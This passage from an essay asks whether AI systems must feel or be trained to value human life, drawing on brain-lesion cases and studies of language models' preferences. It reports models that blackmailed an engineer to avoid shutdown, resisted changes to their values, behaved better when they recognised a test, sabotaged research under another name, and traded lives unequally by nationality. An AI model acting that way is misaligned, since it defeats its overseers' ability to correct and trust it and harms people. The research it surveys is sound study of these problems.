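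EVR's case supports part of what Smith and Haugeland argued, since he became worse at practical life when nothing seemed to matter enough to him. In Legg and Hutter's terms, he became less able to achieve goals in many environments, though his IQ score didn't reflect this. But he made bad decisions about his own money and evenings, so his case doesn't show that caring about others in particular is necessary. His brain had also always relied on feelings to make choices, whereas a machine may be able to choose without them.

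Damage in early childhood has different effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to much the same area before they were 16 months old. They scored fairly normally on intelligence tests and had grown up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings, but both lied, stole and neglected their own children. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas like much younger children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

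Perhaps EVR kept his moral knowledge because he had acquired it over 35 years with his feelings intact. Two cases can't establish this, but they support the developmental version of the necessity claim better than anything in the research on adults. The implication is less direct for language models, because they learned from text written by people whose feelings had developed normally.

### How language models trade off lives

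Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, far more often than they could ask a patient. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used repeated questions to look for stable values in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly had the models choose between two of them, answering only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

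They then treated the value of each outcome to the model as varying around an average:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y*. Each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. If *x* averages 2, *y* averages 1 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

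The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models less often had circular preferences, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, these appeared in under 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time.

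To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people each outcome involved and fitted a curve for each group:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here *N* is the number of people, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's choices. From these curves they calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

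The curve is also logarithmic, so going from one life saved to ten adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000, and the thousandth life adds about a thousandth as much as the first. A system that valued every life equally would produce a straight line. People's concern also grows much more slowly than the number of victims, and a model may have learned this pattern from their writing.

These figures may reveal little about GPT-4o's values. A mother forced to say which of her two children she would save may name one, but her answer doesn't measure how much she values the other. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that GPT-4o's preference for some nationalities largely disappeared when it was allowed to answer that it had no preference. Training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer, which would hide a bias that the forced choices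 reveal. Or GPT-4o may have favored some nationalities only because the question required a choice.

Another problem is that the prompt presents both options as observations about the world, and the model has to say which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. News that ten people in a poor country have recovered from an illness might imply that a clinic has opened there, while the same news from a rich country might imply nothing new. The exchange rate would then partly measure what else the model infers from the news, and not only what it thinks a life is worth.

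In this study, more capable models had more consistent preferences, but those preferences were not always better. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, but also to having their own values changed, whatever those values were. Different models' preferences became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlap in training text.

### Whether good values have to be trained

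Further training can change a capable model's attitude to people while leaving most of its abilities in place. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took a well-behaved model and trained it on harmful examples from one kind of task. Afterwards, it sometimes expressed hostility towards people in conversations about unrelated subjects. The same training had no such effect when the examples included an innocent reason for the request.

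This is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding people makes a system value them, since the model still had its knowledge of what people are. But the hostility spread far beyond the examples, which suggests that a model's attitudes are connected, somewhat as the traits in a person's character are. A developer who tries to remove concern for people from one task may also remove it from others.

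Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to move a model in the other direction. They started with fictional dilemmas in which some Claude models had behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that earlier safety training, mostly on ordinary conversations, hadn't taught the models how to behave when acting on their own, so the models fell back on what they had learned from text in general, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

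The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics and its values | 3% |
| A larger set of those | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 1% |

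Examples of good behaviour alone did little, although they closely resembled the test. The advice resembled the test much less, because a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma, but it worked as well as about 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. It also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

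In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A model can learn to recite such a document without acting on it, but the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. The researchers take this to suggest that the models had "somewhat" internalised it.

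In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Those documents described the values the models were supposed to have. So good behaviour during training doesn't show which values a model has learned, just as two apprentices who are both told to lock the medicine cupboard may think the point is to protect children or to prevent theft.

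Values can also fail to carry over from training to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to 0% partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

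Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since several of the many methods they compared generalised badly. Both groups of researchers attribute better behaviour to particular kinds of training, and neither suggests that greater capability will produce it by itself.

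### Telling concern from imitation

If training gives a model a reliable disposition to protect people's lives, the fact that developers put it there doesn't show that the model fails to recognise the value of life. Much of people's concern for others comes from evolution and their parents, and we don't consider a woman's love for her son fake because her mother taught her to be kind. Similarly, Yoshida and Man chose how much their agents would be affected by a companion's hunger. That choice explains where the agents' helpfulness came from but doesn't settle whether it was real.

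What the disposition responds to is more important than its origin. The swindler also acts as if he cares about the widower, but he will stop when there is no more money to be had. To find out whether a model's concern is like his, researchers can change one feature of a situation at a time:

| Change | Imitation | Concern for life |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike anything in training | Protection often fails | Protection continues |
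| The model has no sign that it is being tested | Behaviour may get worse | Behaviour stays the same |
| The victim has another nationality | The choice may change | The choice stays the same |
| The action would no longer kill anyone | Refusal may continue | The reason to refuse disappears |
| Protecting someone means failing at the assigned task | The model may express regret and carry on | The model accepts some failure |

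Current models have mixed results on such tests. Advice about other people's dilemmas improved Claude's behaviour in its own dilemmas, which copying examples alone would not achieve. But Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when less aware of being tested. Claude Sonnet 4 was also much more likely to sabotage cancer research in one fictional scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If a person were kind only under her own name, she would seem to be playing a part. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

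Behaviour alone may never settle whether a very capable model cares about life, because the model could recognise tests that look nothing like tests to people. Researchers can also examine the model's internal signals. Sahin and colleagues moved a signal for out-of-date information between problems about beliefs, photographs and computer code. Researchers could similarly look for a signal that someone would die, move it between problems about drug doses, bridges and evacuations, and see whether the model's choices change. If one signal made the model more protective in all of them, its good behaviour would probably not be a collection of separate habits. The experiment would need a control for danger in general, since a model might respond the same way to the loss of an expensive machine.

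A defender of the necessity claim may still want more than a disposition that passes all these tests. Developers could presumably use similar methods to make a model just as devoted to protecting mirrors, so the strength of a model's devotion to protecting people can't show that it has recognized a truth about the value of life. Whether the model needs to do more depends on whether there is such a truth. If there is, the model would have to protect people because of what makes their lives valuable, and its explanations would be part of the evidence that it does. But the reasoning that helped in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments was text written for the user, and a model can write a good explanation that had no influence on its choice. If there is no such truth, the model has nothing further to recognize, and valuing people's lives consists in being disposed to protect them for their own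 sake.
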